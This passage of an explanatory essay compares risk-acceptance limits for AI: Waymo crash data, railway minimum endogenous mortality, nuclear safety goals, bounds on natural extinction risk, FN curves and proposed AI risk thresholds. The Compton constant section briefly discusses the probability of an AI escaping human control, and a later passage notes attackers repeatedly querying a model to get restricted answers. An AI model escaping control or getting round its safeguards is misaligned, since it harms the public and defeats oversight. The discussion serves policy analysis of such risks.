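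The improvement varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco. It had 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes, but it covers different years and a different kind of crash. Waymo also gives busy districts more weight, which may raise its human baseline there. Together, the two results support less confidence that the cars beat a careful driver in San Francisco than the 90% figure suggests.

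IIHS criticized the data more than the cars. American companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate its competitors' crash rates. The researchers also had to delete hundreds of duplicate reports and judge the severity of each crash by hand. They classed only 22% of 736 crashes as police-reportable. If they had put twice as many of Waymo's crashes in that category, its 68% advantage would have shrunk to about 36%.

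Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results don't cover motorways or heavy snow, and they don't measure the safety of other companies' cars.

A crash rate per mile also leaves out how many miles people travel. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by over 80% before its service increased crashes, but the threshold depends on what its rides replace. If they replace trips in human-driven cars, those miles could multiply more than fivefold before injury crashes rose, whereas every road mile that replaces train travel adds some risk.

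### What the data show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most about three of its crashes were fatal, unless police reports are missing. Three fatal crashes would show no improvement over humans, and even zero would not quite be enough to show an improvement with 95% confidence. The national rate is also a rough guide because it includes motorways and country roads.

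The serious injuries still give some evidence about deaths. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same distance, and only a few of those would have been fatal. For Waymo's cars to be as deadly as human drivers, nearly all of their serious crashes would have to kill someone. That is possible but unlikely, so deaths have probably fallen too, though nobody can say by how much.

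Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in their place. The simulated car avoided 100% of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The method is useful for studying crashes that humans cause, but it can't reveal deaths that only an automated car would cause.

### The case for accepting a small improvement

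The main argument for a low bar is that human drivers will keep killing people during the wait for safer cars. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country. Automated cars that are 10% safer are ready now, and cars that are 90% safer will be ready in ten years. Replacing every human driver now would save 100 lives a year, or 1,000 before the better cars arrive.

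The argument depends on early deployment not delaying the better cars. Early deployment may bring them sooner, because companies learn from having cars on the road. But if a shocking crash led the government to ban automated cars for a while, each year of delay to the better cars would mean 900 more deaths, and a delay of just over 13 months would cancel the whole gain from deploying early.

A small improvement is also very hard to confirm. By the method above, 95% confidence in a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 22 billion miles of driving. A regulator who accepted cars that appeared 10% safer would sometimes license cars that were more dangerous than human drivers. The case for early deployment is therefore much stronger when the cars already have far fewer injury crashes, as Waymo's do, than when a developer predicts a narrow advantage from simulations.

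### New victims and negligent acts

Koopman has long argued that a good average is not enough, because it can hide harm to people who were safer before. For example, if human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians, total deaths would fall from 100 to 70. The automated cars would pass a test of positive risk balance even though pedestrian deaths would double. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, also warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences.

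A defender can answer that nearly every safety measure harms somebody who would otherwise have been unharmed. The German commission compared programming cars to minimise casualties with compulsory vaccination, which may injure a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be. But the commission required the programming to reduce the risk to every road user equally. The imaginary city fails that condition, and a pedestrian there has good reason to object before anyone is hurt.

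The British draft addresses this by stating that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This wording would still permit some increase, and the result depends on which groups a regulator examines. Cars could be safer for pedestrians as a whole but more dangerous for wheelchair users. In Waymo's data, injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, so none of these groups seems to have become less safe. The smallest reduction was in rear-end collisions, which fell by 48% and make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

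Koopman's other objection is that a company should not be able to use its fleet's excellent statistics to excuse a robotaxi that runs a red light and kills someone. A human driver who did the same could not avoid liability by pointing to 30 years of perfect driving.

The usual reply separates liability from licensing. A court can make the company pay for the death while a regulator lets the fleet continue, because removing it would put human drivers, who are more dangerous, back on the road. This is right for an isolated mistake, but less convincing if every car in the fleet uses the same software and would run the same light tomorrow, since the regulator could then demand a repair while keeping the benefits of the rest of the system. The British draft makes it easier to demand one by listing behaviours as well as outcomes. Ignoring a red light breaches its first principle even if the fleet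 has fewer crashes than human drivers do.

### What the public asks for

People often want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. A survey of 499 people, published by Liu, Yang and Xu in 2019, implied that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. In Britain, 56% of those who answered an earlier government consultation supported a "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. Research by the consultancy DG Cities found that raising the standard above that of careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support.

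Surveys like these have the same weakness as the 1978 study of acceptable risk, because respondents can ask for more safety without giving anything up. Someone who demands a fivefold improvement may not have considered how many people human drivers would kill before a company achieved it. Responses also depend on how the standard is worded. In six workshops that the British government commissioned, people were more willing to accept "careful and competent" once they understood it meant better than average.

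The demand is still reasonable for many of the people who make it. A sober, attentive driver has fewer crashes than average, so switching to a robotaxi that is only slightly better than average would put them in more danger, even if it made the city safer. In the earlier example, where careful drivers have 63 crashes for every 100 among all drivers, such a person would be safer in the robotaxi only if it were more than 37% safer than average. A fivefold improvement is also achievable. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is slightly more than that, although nobody yet knows whether it holds for deaths.

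## A small fraction of natural mortality

A human baseline is hard to find for most tasks other than driving, and some tasks AI systems may do have no human equivalent. Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) avoids this problem by using a table of death rates as its reference point. It allows a new system to add only a small fraction of the risk of death that people already face at the safest age.

### How MEM reaches its limit

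Railway engineers know MEM from the European standard EN 50126. Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries*, give the derivation:

1. Find the age group with the lowest death rate. In well-developed countries this is children between 5 and 15, of whom about 2 in 10,000 die each year.
2. Assume that everyone faces the risks of 20 technical systems at once. The railway is one of them.
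3. Allow each system a twentieth of that death rate, or 5%.

The limit is therefore 5% of 2 in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000 per person per year. Starting from the lowest rate makes the rule cautious for everyone else, since the same added risk is a much smaller share of an 80-year-old's risk than of a child's.

Spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, the limit comes to about one in a billion per hour. This resembles the aviation limit, but that limit applies to one kind of failure on one aircraft during an hour of flight, while MEM's applies to one person's chance of dying during any hour of the year, including hours spent asleep. A commuter who spends 500 hours a year on trains could face a risk of one in 50 million per hour of travel and still be within the yearly limit.

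The sources disagree about which deaths the starting figure counts. Knochenhauer and colleagues describe it as mortality from natural causes, such as illness. Haugen and Rausand use the same 2 in 10,000 but count deaths from work, machines, transport and sport. Both readings give the same limit but justify it differently. If the figure counts deaths from natural causes, 20 systems at the limit would together double a healthy child's risk of death. If it counts deaths from technology, all existing systems together already cause 2 in 10,000, and a new system at the limit is about as dangerous as the average existing one. MEM is then close to a comparison with existing systems.

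### MEM on the Swiss railways

*A possible universal approach for risk assessments* (Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter, 2016) describes how the signalling department of the Swiss Federal Railways uses the rule. The engineers estimate how many deaths a hazard would cause each year, divide those deaths among the people who use the system most, such as commuters, and compare the result with a limit of 1 in 100,000. For train drivers the limit is 1 in 10,000, because a driver has more influence over whether an accident happens. Above the limit, safety measures are compulsory whatever they cost. Below it, the engineers apply ALARP.

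Suppose a signalling fault would kill 0.2 people a year on average. If the line has 50,000 regular commuters, each faces an annual risk of 4 in a million, and the fault passes the first test. If it has only 10,000, the risk is 20 in a million, and the railway must fix the fault whatever it costs. Bianco and colleagues report that, in practice, the risk to passengers is usually within their limit, while the risk to railway workers exceeds theirs more often.

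The British framework has the same structure, but both Swiss ceilings are ten times lower than HSE's.

The Swiss engineers account for societal risk in the ALARP step, where they multiply the expected harm by an "aversion factor" of 0.8 times the square root of the number of deaths. The factor is 0.8 for an accident that kills one person and 8 for one that kills 100, so a single accident with 100 deaths justifies ten times as much spending as 100 accidents with one death each. Bianco and colleagues call the concept controversial. It reflects how the public reacts to disasters, and someone who values every life equally has no obvious reason to spend more on preventing deaths that happen in the same accident.

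### The American nuclear safety goals

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a similar idea for reactors. It began work on safety goals after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025. The final policy dates from 1986 and includes two numerical objectives:

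- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Guidance for new reactor designs expresses these two objectives as 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per year of a plant's operation. The implied background risks are 1 in 2,000 a year for accidents and 1 in 500 for cancer. Together, the objectives allow someone living near a plant about a quarter of the risk that MEM allows.

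The choice of distance can greatly change how dangerous an accident looks. The commission first proposed to average the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, an area 25 times as large as the 10-mile circle. If nearly all the radiation fell within 10 miles and people lived evenly across the area, the wider circle would have made the same accident look almost 25 times less dangerous. An AI developer could similarly make a system look safer by averaging its risk over the whole world. A medical chatbot that killed 8,000 of its million heaviest users each year would add only one in a million to the average person's annual risk of death, but it would add 1 in 125 to the risk of each of those users. The Swiss practice of dividing deaths among commuters avoids this mistake.

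The commission uses the objectives to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, not as conditions for a licence. In 1990 it said that the uncertainties in risk estimates were still too great to use the objectives for anything more. Engineers usually estimate two proxies for the objectives: how often a reactor's core would suffer damage, with a benchmark of less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and how often a large early release of radiation would follow.

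The policy also leaves out some important harms. It has no objective for contaminated land, although the NRC's staff cited Chernobyl as evidence that contamination can be a major loss. The 1983 version excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because there was no basis for measuring those risks. The equivalent for AI would be to exclude deliberate misuse, one of the main dangers frontier developers worry about.

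### Why use background mortality at all

These rules need very little information about anything other than the new system. A regulator could apply MEM to a technology with no predecessor or human counterpart, where GAMAB and positive risk balance would have no baseline for comparison. Unlike ALARP, MEM also doesn't require anyone to put a monetary value on a life, and an operator who can't bring a person's risk under the limit has to stop operating the system.

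The argument for such limits is that everyone is owed the same minimum protection. Aven (2007), in *On the Ethical Justification for the Use of Risk Acceptance Criteria*, points out that this argument relies on critical assumptions, including that a low accident risk is valuable in itself. Someone who rejects that assumption will ask what else the money spent on meeting the limit could have bought. If a railway spends £50 million to bring a few drivers under the limit, and the same money would have saved 20 lives at level crossings, the limit has led to more deaths overall. A defender of the limit has to accept this and hold that the drivers' claim to protection comes first.

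Background mortality at least gives the limit a scale people can understand. The NRC chose 0.1% because it was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry. The NRC was judging which added risks are too small to matter, so its reasoning doesn't depend on anyone having consented to the background risk.

### Natural does not mean acceptable

Parents do not accept that 2 in 10,000 children die each year, and governments pay for vaccines and hospitals to reduce the number. Starr's idea of using the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks has the same problem, and the people Fischhoff and colleagues surveyed mostly thought existing risks were too high. A small fraction of an unacceptable risk may still be tolerable, but only because the fraction is small.

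Mortality data can't settle which fraction is right, so someone has to choose it, and people have chosen very different ones. MEM allows 5%. The NRC allows 0.1%, although many in the nuclear industry wanted 1%. In 1981 Starr, then at the Electric Power Research Institute, suggested designing reactors so that their risk would be about a hundredth of the minimum risk from natural hazards.

The limit also changes with the background death rate. If better medicine halved the death rate of children, MEM would halve the risk that a railway may impose, even if the railway was no more dangerous and its passengers were no less willing to accept the risk. Some people will welcome a standard that becomes stricter as a society prospers, but the same rule would loosen the limit during an epidemic, or allow a company to sell a more dangerous product in a country where more children die. For software that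 people use in 150 countries, somebody would have to decide which children's death rate to use.

Engineers avoid the problem by not updating the figure. Knochenhauer and colleagues in 2010 and Bianco and colleagues in 2016 both used a limit of 1 in 100,000 without recalculating it from that year's death rates. Some Norwegian offshore operators have adopted the same number for members of the public without deriving it from mortality. In practice, MEM is a fixed limit accompanied by an explanation of its origin. This makes it more stable but removes most of the basis for saying that it follows from a fact about nature.

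### One system or thousands

The least defensible step in MEM is the assumption that people face 20 technical systems. If they face 100, each allowed to add a risk of death of 1 in 100,000 a year, the permitted total is 1 in 1,000 a year, five times the death rate that the rule started from. A rough count is acceptable for railways because a country has one main railway network and few other technologies on that scale, but AI has no comparable natural unit to count.

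If all AI counts as one system, every model and product shares a single allowance of 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 products and equal shares, each may add a risk of 1 in 100 million. No company could show that it met such a limit. Equal shares would also make little sense, since a spelling checker doesn't need the same allowance as a surgical robot. Somebody would have to divide the allowance and refuse new products once it ran out.

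If every product counts as its own system, each gets the full risk allowance of 1 in 100,000. A person who faced the risks of all 1,000 products could then have a 1 in 100 chance of being killed by AI each year, 50 times the death rate of children. Companies could also split a product in two to double its allowance.

Reactors mostly avoid this difficulty because they are far apart. A plant in Arizona adds almost nothing to the risk of somebody who lives beside a plant in Georgia, so the NRC can give each plant its own 0.1%. The risk from popular AI models isn't local. Someone who has never used any of them could still die in an attack that one of them made possible, and every new model adds to that person's risk.

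Another option is to count AI as part of whatever it controls. The risk from a model that sets railway signals would then count toward the railway's share, and the risk from a model that doses patients toward medicine's. This is sensible for narrow uses, and the people who already assess those systems could assess the model too. It fails when many systems use the same model. If one model caused half the permitted risk in each of the 20 systems, every system could pass while the model added 1 in 10,000 to each person's yearly risk, ten times what MEM allows any single system.

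It is probably best to set an allowance for AI as a whole and divide it first by kind of harm, then by company. In 1985 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety supported a similar principle, that no single issue or type of accident should use up more than about a tenth of an objective. An AI regulator could likewise keep any one route to harm, such as help with biological weapons, from using up the whole allowance. The regulator would still need to estimate each developer's contribution, so this approach would lose one of MEM's main advantages, which is that it requires so little information.

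### 80,000 deaths a year

Like HSE's ceilings, MEM limits each person's risk but not the total number of deaths. For an AI system that affects everyone, it allows

8 billion people × 1 in 100,000 per year = 80,000 deaths a year.

A railway at the same limit in a country of 10 million people could kill at most 100 people a year, and only if every inhabitant were as exposed as a regular commuter. The rule comes from a setting where the number of people at risk was always fairly small, so nobody needed to multiply the risk per person by the number of people exposed.

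The American objectives don't solve this, even though one of them refers to "the population". The NRC's advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective actually limits individual risk, because it doesn't depend on how many people are affected. The policy has a separate goal for society, that the total risk from nuclear power should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. That goal has no number and brings back a comparison with existing systems.

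Whether 80,000 deaths would be too many depends on what people got in return, which MEM does not measure. An AI system that caused 100,000 deaths a year through its mistakes would fail the test even if it prevented 500,000 through better diagnosis, while a video app that caused 80,000 deaths a year and prevented none would pass.

MEM also does not distinguish between 80,000 scattered deaths a year and a small chance of losing everyone. An AI system with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of killing all 8 billion people gives each person exactly the permitted risk, and the expected number of deaths is again 80,000 a year. A regulator who thinks this is worse than scattered deaths needs to add an aversion to large accidents, and the permitted chance depends heavily on how strong that aversion is. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed a mild version, with a coefficient of 1.2 for early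 deaths. Used as an exponent on the number of deaths, it would cut the permitted chance of killing everyone from 1 in 100,000 a year to about 1 in 10 million. The Swiss square root would cut it to about 1 in 9 billion. Neither group meant its factor for accidents this large, and the two results differ by a factor of nearly 1,000, so this approach gives little guidance.

### The natural rate of human extinction

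Humanity also faces a natural risk of extinction, from asteroids, volcanoes and causes nobody has thought of. If it is acceptable for a railway to add a small fraction to the natural death rate of individuals, perhaps it is acceptable for an AI system to add a small fraction to the natural extinction rate of the species. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) calculates how high that natural rate could be.

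Adding up the known hazards would miss the unknown ones, so they used the length of time that humans have already survived. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ and doesn't change, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). This is the same formula that gives the chance of a fleet of cars driving a certain distance without a death. A high rate would make humanity's long survival very unlikely, so the record rules high rates out. For a survival of 200,000 years, the rate at which that chance falls to 10% is

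e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1, so μ ≈ 2.3 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 1 in 87,000 per year.

They repeated the calculation with a much stricter standard of evidence and with the longer record of the whole genus *Homo*:

| Record of survival | Chance of surviving that long at the bound | Upper bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 |
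| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 |

Survivorship bias could distort this calculation, because only a species that has survived can do it. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every scientist would find a record at least that long, even if almost all such species died out first. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long a species takes to become capable of such research. The bias was small when this could happen early by chance, because with a high extinction rate, most species that reached science would have done so quickly and would find a short record. In the simplest model, the bounds rose by less than a factor of two. The bias became severe only when an early start was almost impossible, which they consider implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became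 widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Other evidence is consistent with the bounds. The extinction rate of a typical mammal species is less than two per million years, and asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years. One estimate puts very large volcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, which would exceed the second bound if every such eruption caused human extinction. But humans survived the most severe eruption of the past 2 million years, about 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after it.

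The bounds cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so they do not apply to nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, which early humans never faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the risks that humans create are probably greater than the natural ones, and give the Cuban missile crisis as an example. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If just one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their loosest bound. Both inputs are guesses, so the calculation is only a reason to take seriously the possibility that human-made risks exceed natural ones.

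In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Ord put the natural risk at about 1 in 10,000, or roughly one in a million a year, and the risk from AI at about 1 in 10. The natural figure fits the survival record well. The AI figure is a personal judgement with no comparable record behind it, but even if it were 100 times too high, the risk from AI would still be ten times the natural risk.

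### Holding AI below the natural background

If a regulator required the yearly risk of extinction from all AI to stay below 1 in 870,000, AI that met the requirement would not be the dominant danger to the species. A century at that limit would add a risk of about 1 in 8,700. Applying MEM's 5% would tighten the limit to about 1 in 17 million a year, and the NRC's 0.1% would tighten it to 1 in 870 million. Other proposals set a cap on extinction risk without comparing it to natural risk.

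The requirement has a flaw that MEM doesn't have. Statisticians measure the death rate of children directly, but the natural extinction rate is known only to be below some bound. If the true rate were 1 in 100 million a year, an AI risk of one in a million a year would meet the requirement while being 100 times greater than the natural risk. Worse, the bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues hold with the most confidence, 1 in 14,000 a year, is also the most permissive limit, because a higher bound is less likely to be wrong but allows more risk. It would allow AI to cause an expected 570,000 deaths a year.

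Meeting the limit would not make the risk acceptable either. Unlike a supervolcano eruption, training a model is a company's choice, and the people it endangers can reasonably ask why they should bear even a small extra risk for the company's benefit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that reducing natural extinction risk may itself be worthwhile, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. If so, the natural level of risk is a poor guide to how much risk people should accept.

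The limit also covers very few possible disasters. As *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, to cause extinction. An AI system with a 1% yearly chance of killing a billion people, and no chance of killing the rest, would meet the limit.

An AI system that exceeds the limit shouldn't necessarily be stopped, because it could reduce other risks by more than it adds. For example, it might add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of extinction but help prevent pandemics and wars that would otherwise have added 1 in 10,000. A regulator could account for this by limiting the net change in risk. But whether a system met the limit would then depend on the developer's estimate of how many disasters its product will prevent, and a limit that ignores benefits is attractive partly because it doesn't rely on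 such estimates.

Nobody could check compliance from experience. By the same survival formula, ruling out a rate above 1 in 870,000 a year would take 2 million years of AI without an extinction. Ten years would rule out only rates above roughly one in five a year. Nuclear engineers also lack a long enough record, so they estimate risk by modelling how pumps, valves and operators could fail in sequence. Knochenhauer and colleagues found that these estimates change a lot over time and mostly rise, as analysts widen the scope and add detail. A first estimate of AI extinction risk that fell just under the limit would probably rise above it later.

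## A fixed limit on catastrophe

An authority can set a limit on catastrophe by naming the highest acceptable probability of a disaster of a given size, without using a baseline such as the natural extinction rate. Competitors' models, human error rates and the cost of compliance then don't affect the limit. The main argument for this approach is that some losses are too large to trade against anything else. HSE holds that society rejects some hazards, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme.

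### How regulators limit large accidents

Regulators often express such limits on an FN curve, a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people. The horizontal axis shows N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents with at least N deaths. The regulator draws a line on the graph, and a plant's curve should stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online textbook, gives a general formula for the line:

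F(N) ≤ C ÷ N^α.

C is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α sets how steeply the line falls. When both axes go up in powers of ten, the line is straight with a slope of −α.

With a slope of −1, accidents that kill ten times as many people are allowed to happen a tenth as often. This line is neutral about size because it allows the same number of expected deaths from large and small accidents. With a slope of −2, they must be 100 times rarer. That line is averse to large accidents because one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each.

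HSE's limit is a single point on the graph. HSE considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000. It based this fixed limit on a comparison with one existing site, Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament had discussed reports on the danger to residents there, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

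HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical hazards and has since been withdrawn, extended this point into a line with a slope of −1, which gives C = 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.01. Knochenhauer and colleagues report that some Norwegian offshore operators have used the same line for risks to outsiders. The Dutch line for industrial sites has a C of 0.001 and a slope of −2.

| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended at slope −1 | Dutch line |
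|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million billion |

These limits are less rigid than they look. HSE calls its figure a guideline, and the withdrawn guidance told inspectors not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. Dutch authorities could let a site exceed the line if they justified the decision, and had to justify the risk even for a site below it. The newer Dutch environment act replaces this test with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*.

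The Dutch line also depends on how many sites there are. Dutch advisers on flood defences proposed a national limit on an activity's expected yearly deaths plus three standard deviations, a measure of how much the total varies. Suppose that limit is 3 deaths, and each of 1,000 sites has an independent yearly chance p of an accident that kills N people. For large accidents the expected deaths are small enough to ignore, so the standard deviation can be at most 1:

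N × √(1,000p) ≤ 1, so p ≤ 0.001 ÷ N².

This is the Dutch line. If only ten sites shared the total risk, each could have 100 times as much. Likewise, a limit for one AI model makes sense only with an assumption about how many models share the total.

An AI regulator who wanted to copy an existing risk limit would find many to choose from. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for Swiss installations and tunnels. HSE also warns that its criteria may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and AI is at least as different from a chemical plant as those are.

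### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a method for using such limits but don't suggest a specific number. A company or regulator would first state how much risk is acceptable, then model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. The results would help set capability thresholds, which identify the abilities that require stronger safeguards. Companies would mostly base their decisions on these thresholds.

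Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. Analysts estimate that five groups a year would use the model to try to make a weapon, and that one in ten of those who succeeded would carry out such an attack. If the model raises each group's chance of making the weapon by p, the limit requires

5 × p × 0.1 ≤ 1 in 10,000, so p ≤ 1 in 5,000.

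A company can't easily test for such a small effect. To show with 95% confidence that the limit is met, about 15,000 volunteers would have to try to make the weapon with the model's help and all fail, even if nobody could make it without the model. If safeguards stopped 99% of the groups from getting help, the acceptable increase would rise to one in 50, and 150 volunteers would be enough. The company could then set its capability threshold at that level, but it would need good evidence that the safeguards work 99% of the time.

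The limit also has to specify which harms it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. If an AI regulator applied the full limit separately to each route to disaster, the total permitted risk would grow each time somebody identified another route.

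Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, at least until estimates improve. A company could keep a capability threshold that seemed too lenient if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate, or if the model's benefits were large. This is sensible given how uncertain the estimates are, but it makes the ceiling much less fixed.

### Russell's limit on extinction

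In an interview quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, reasons that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

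Those multiples imply that AI's present risk is about one in 1,000 a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Many people in the field give higher odds of catastrophe, though not always of extinction. The same article reports estimates of 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes researchers' odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher.

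Russell's figure for a meltdown is stricter than the American limits. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, gives those limits as one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in a million for a large release of radiation. Applied to the core-damage limit, the same reasoning would allow a yearly extinction risk between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

The step from meltdown to extinction is much more lenient. Russell would require extinction to be only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, although it would kill 8 million times as many people as a meltdown with 1,000 deaths. If such a meltdown is allowed once in 10 million years, a limit that fell in proportion to the number of deaths would allow extinction once in 80 trillion years, and no evidence could show that a technology met that limit.

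Russell's range is easier to defend as a limit on individual risk. At one in 100 million a year, each person's added risk of death would be a hundredth of the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. Expected deaths would be 80 a year, compared with 80,000 under MEM. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent could reasonably demand a lower limit.

### The Compton constant

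Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists worried that the explosion could start a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. The physicist Arthur Compton said in a 1959 interview that the test had gone ahead after the odds were calculated. dev.ua, citing *The Guardian*, reports odds of slightly less than one in 3 million.

In 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three students proposed that AI companies make a similar calculation of the "Compton constant", which they define as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark's calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to a *Guardian* article archived by News Sniffer as *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*.

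Even with an estimate of the Compton constant, somebody still has to decide what value would be too high. A limit set at Compton's reported odds would be about 30 to 300 times more lenient than Russell's range. Compton's odds were also for a single explosion, while Russell's are per year. If companies released ten dangerous models a year, each with a one in 3 million chance of causing extinction, the yearly risk would be about one in 300,000.

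The comparison with 1945 is also weak because an AI's chance of escaping depends partly on how companies train it, what access they give it and how well people watch it. The "constant" could therefore change with every model and every safeguard, whereas physicists could use measurements and nuclear theory to calculate whether the atmosphere could ignite.

### Tiers and safety margins

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes several limits instead of one. The memo came out of an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Companies would sort each model into a tier by the probability and severity of the harm it could cause, and each tier would require particular safeguards. Companies could not release a model that stayed in the top tier despite its safeguards. In one illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not.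 The memo leaves the real cut-offs to governments and public deliberation.

Because risk estimates can be wrong, the memo recommends a safety buffer below each cut-off. If the cut-off for the top tier were one in 10,000 and estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, any model with an estimated risk above one in 100,000 would go into the top tier. The buffer would be larger where measurements are worse or the possible harm is greater.

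The Oxford group thinks numbers work best for cyberattacks, because organisations already report incidents and minor attacks that use AI will probably come before major ones. For risks that nobody can quantify, companies would describe a set of harmful scenarios and base the tiers on how much of each scenario had come true. Loss of control may be one of these risks, because its possible outcomes vary so much. If so, the tiers would have no number for one of the dangers that most worry Russell and Tegmark.

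*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from another group at Berkeley, also calls for wide safety margins and recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds over waiting for better data. Its definition of intolerable risk includes severe inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes to social norms, as well as threats to public safety. It doesn't recommend a standard scale of severity or definitive probabilities. This broad definition is reasonable, since mass discrimination can be intolerable without killing anyone, but an FN curve counts only deaths, so it can't limit such harms.

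### Have AI developers escaped the older limits?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI developers are replacing the strict limits of nuclear and defence engineering with weaker ones of their own. They blame the belief that America must win an AI race with China. They point out that Starr worked during a real nuclear arms race and still recommended that nobody's yearly risk of death from nuclear power should exceed one in 10,000, with a far lower target for new designs.

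One older limit is the safety integrity level, which sets how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. At level 1, the most lenient, it may fail 1% to 10% of the time, and at level 4, 0.001% to 0.01%. AI companies' frameworks instead contain aims such as not causing a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the catastrophe or giving a probability.

xAI is a partial exception, with its limit of one answer to every 20 restricted questions. But a 5% failure rate would only reach level 1, and an attacker can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would probably get an answer within 14 attempts.

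This is good evidence that AI companies haven't adopted the older limits, but it doesn't show that a regulator has relaxed one. The military evidence is more worrying. The US Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to develop ways to evaluate AI models for defence. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the task force tested general capabilities instead of using traditional safety methods, and ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid" experimentation. The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had inherent security vulnerabilities and were not recommended for operational use.

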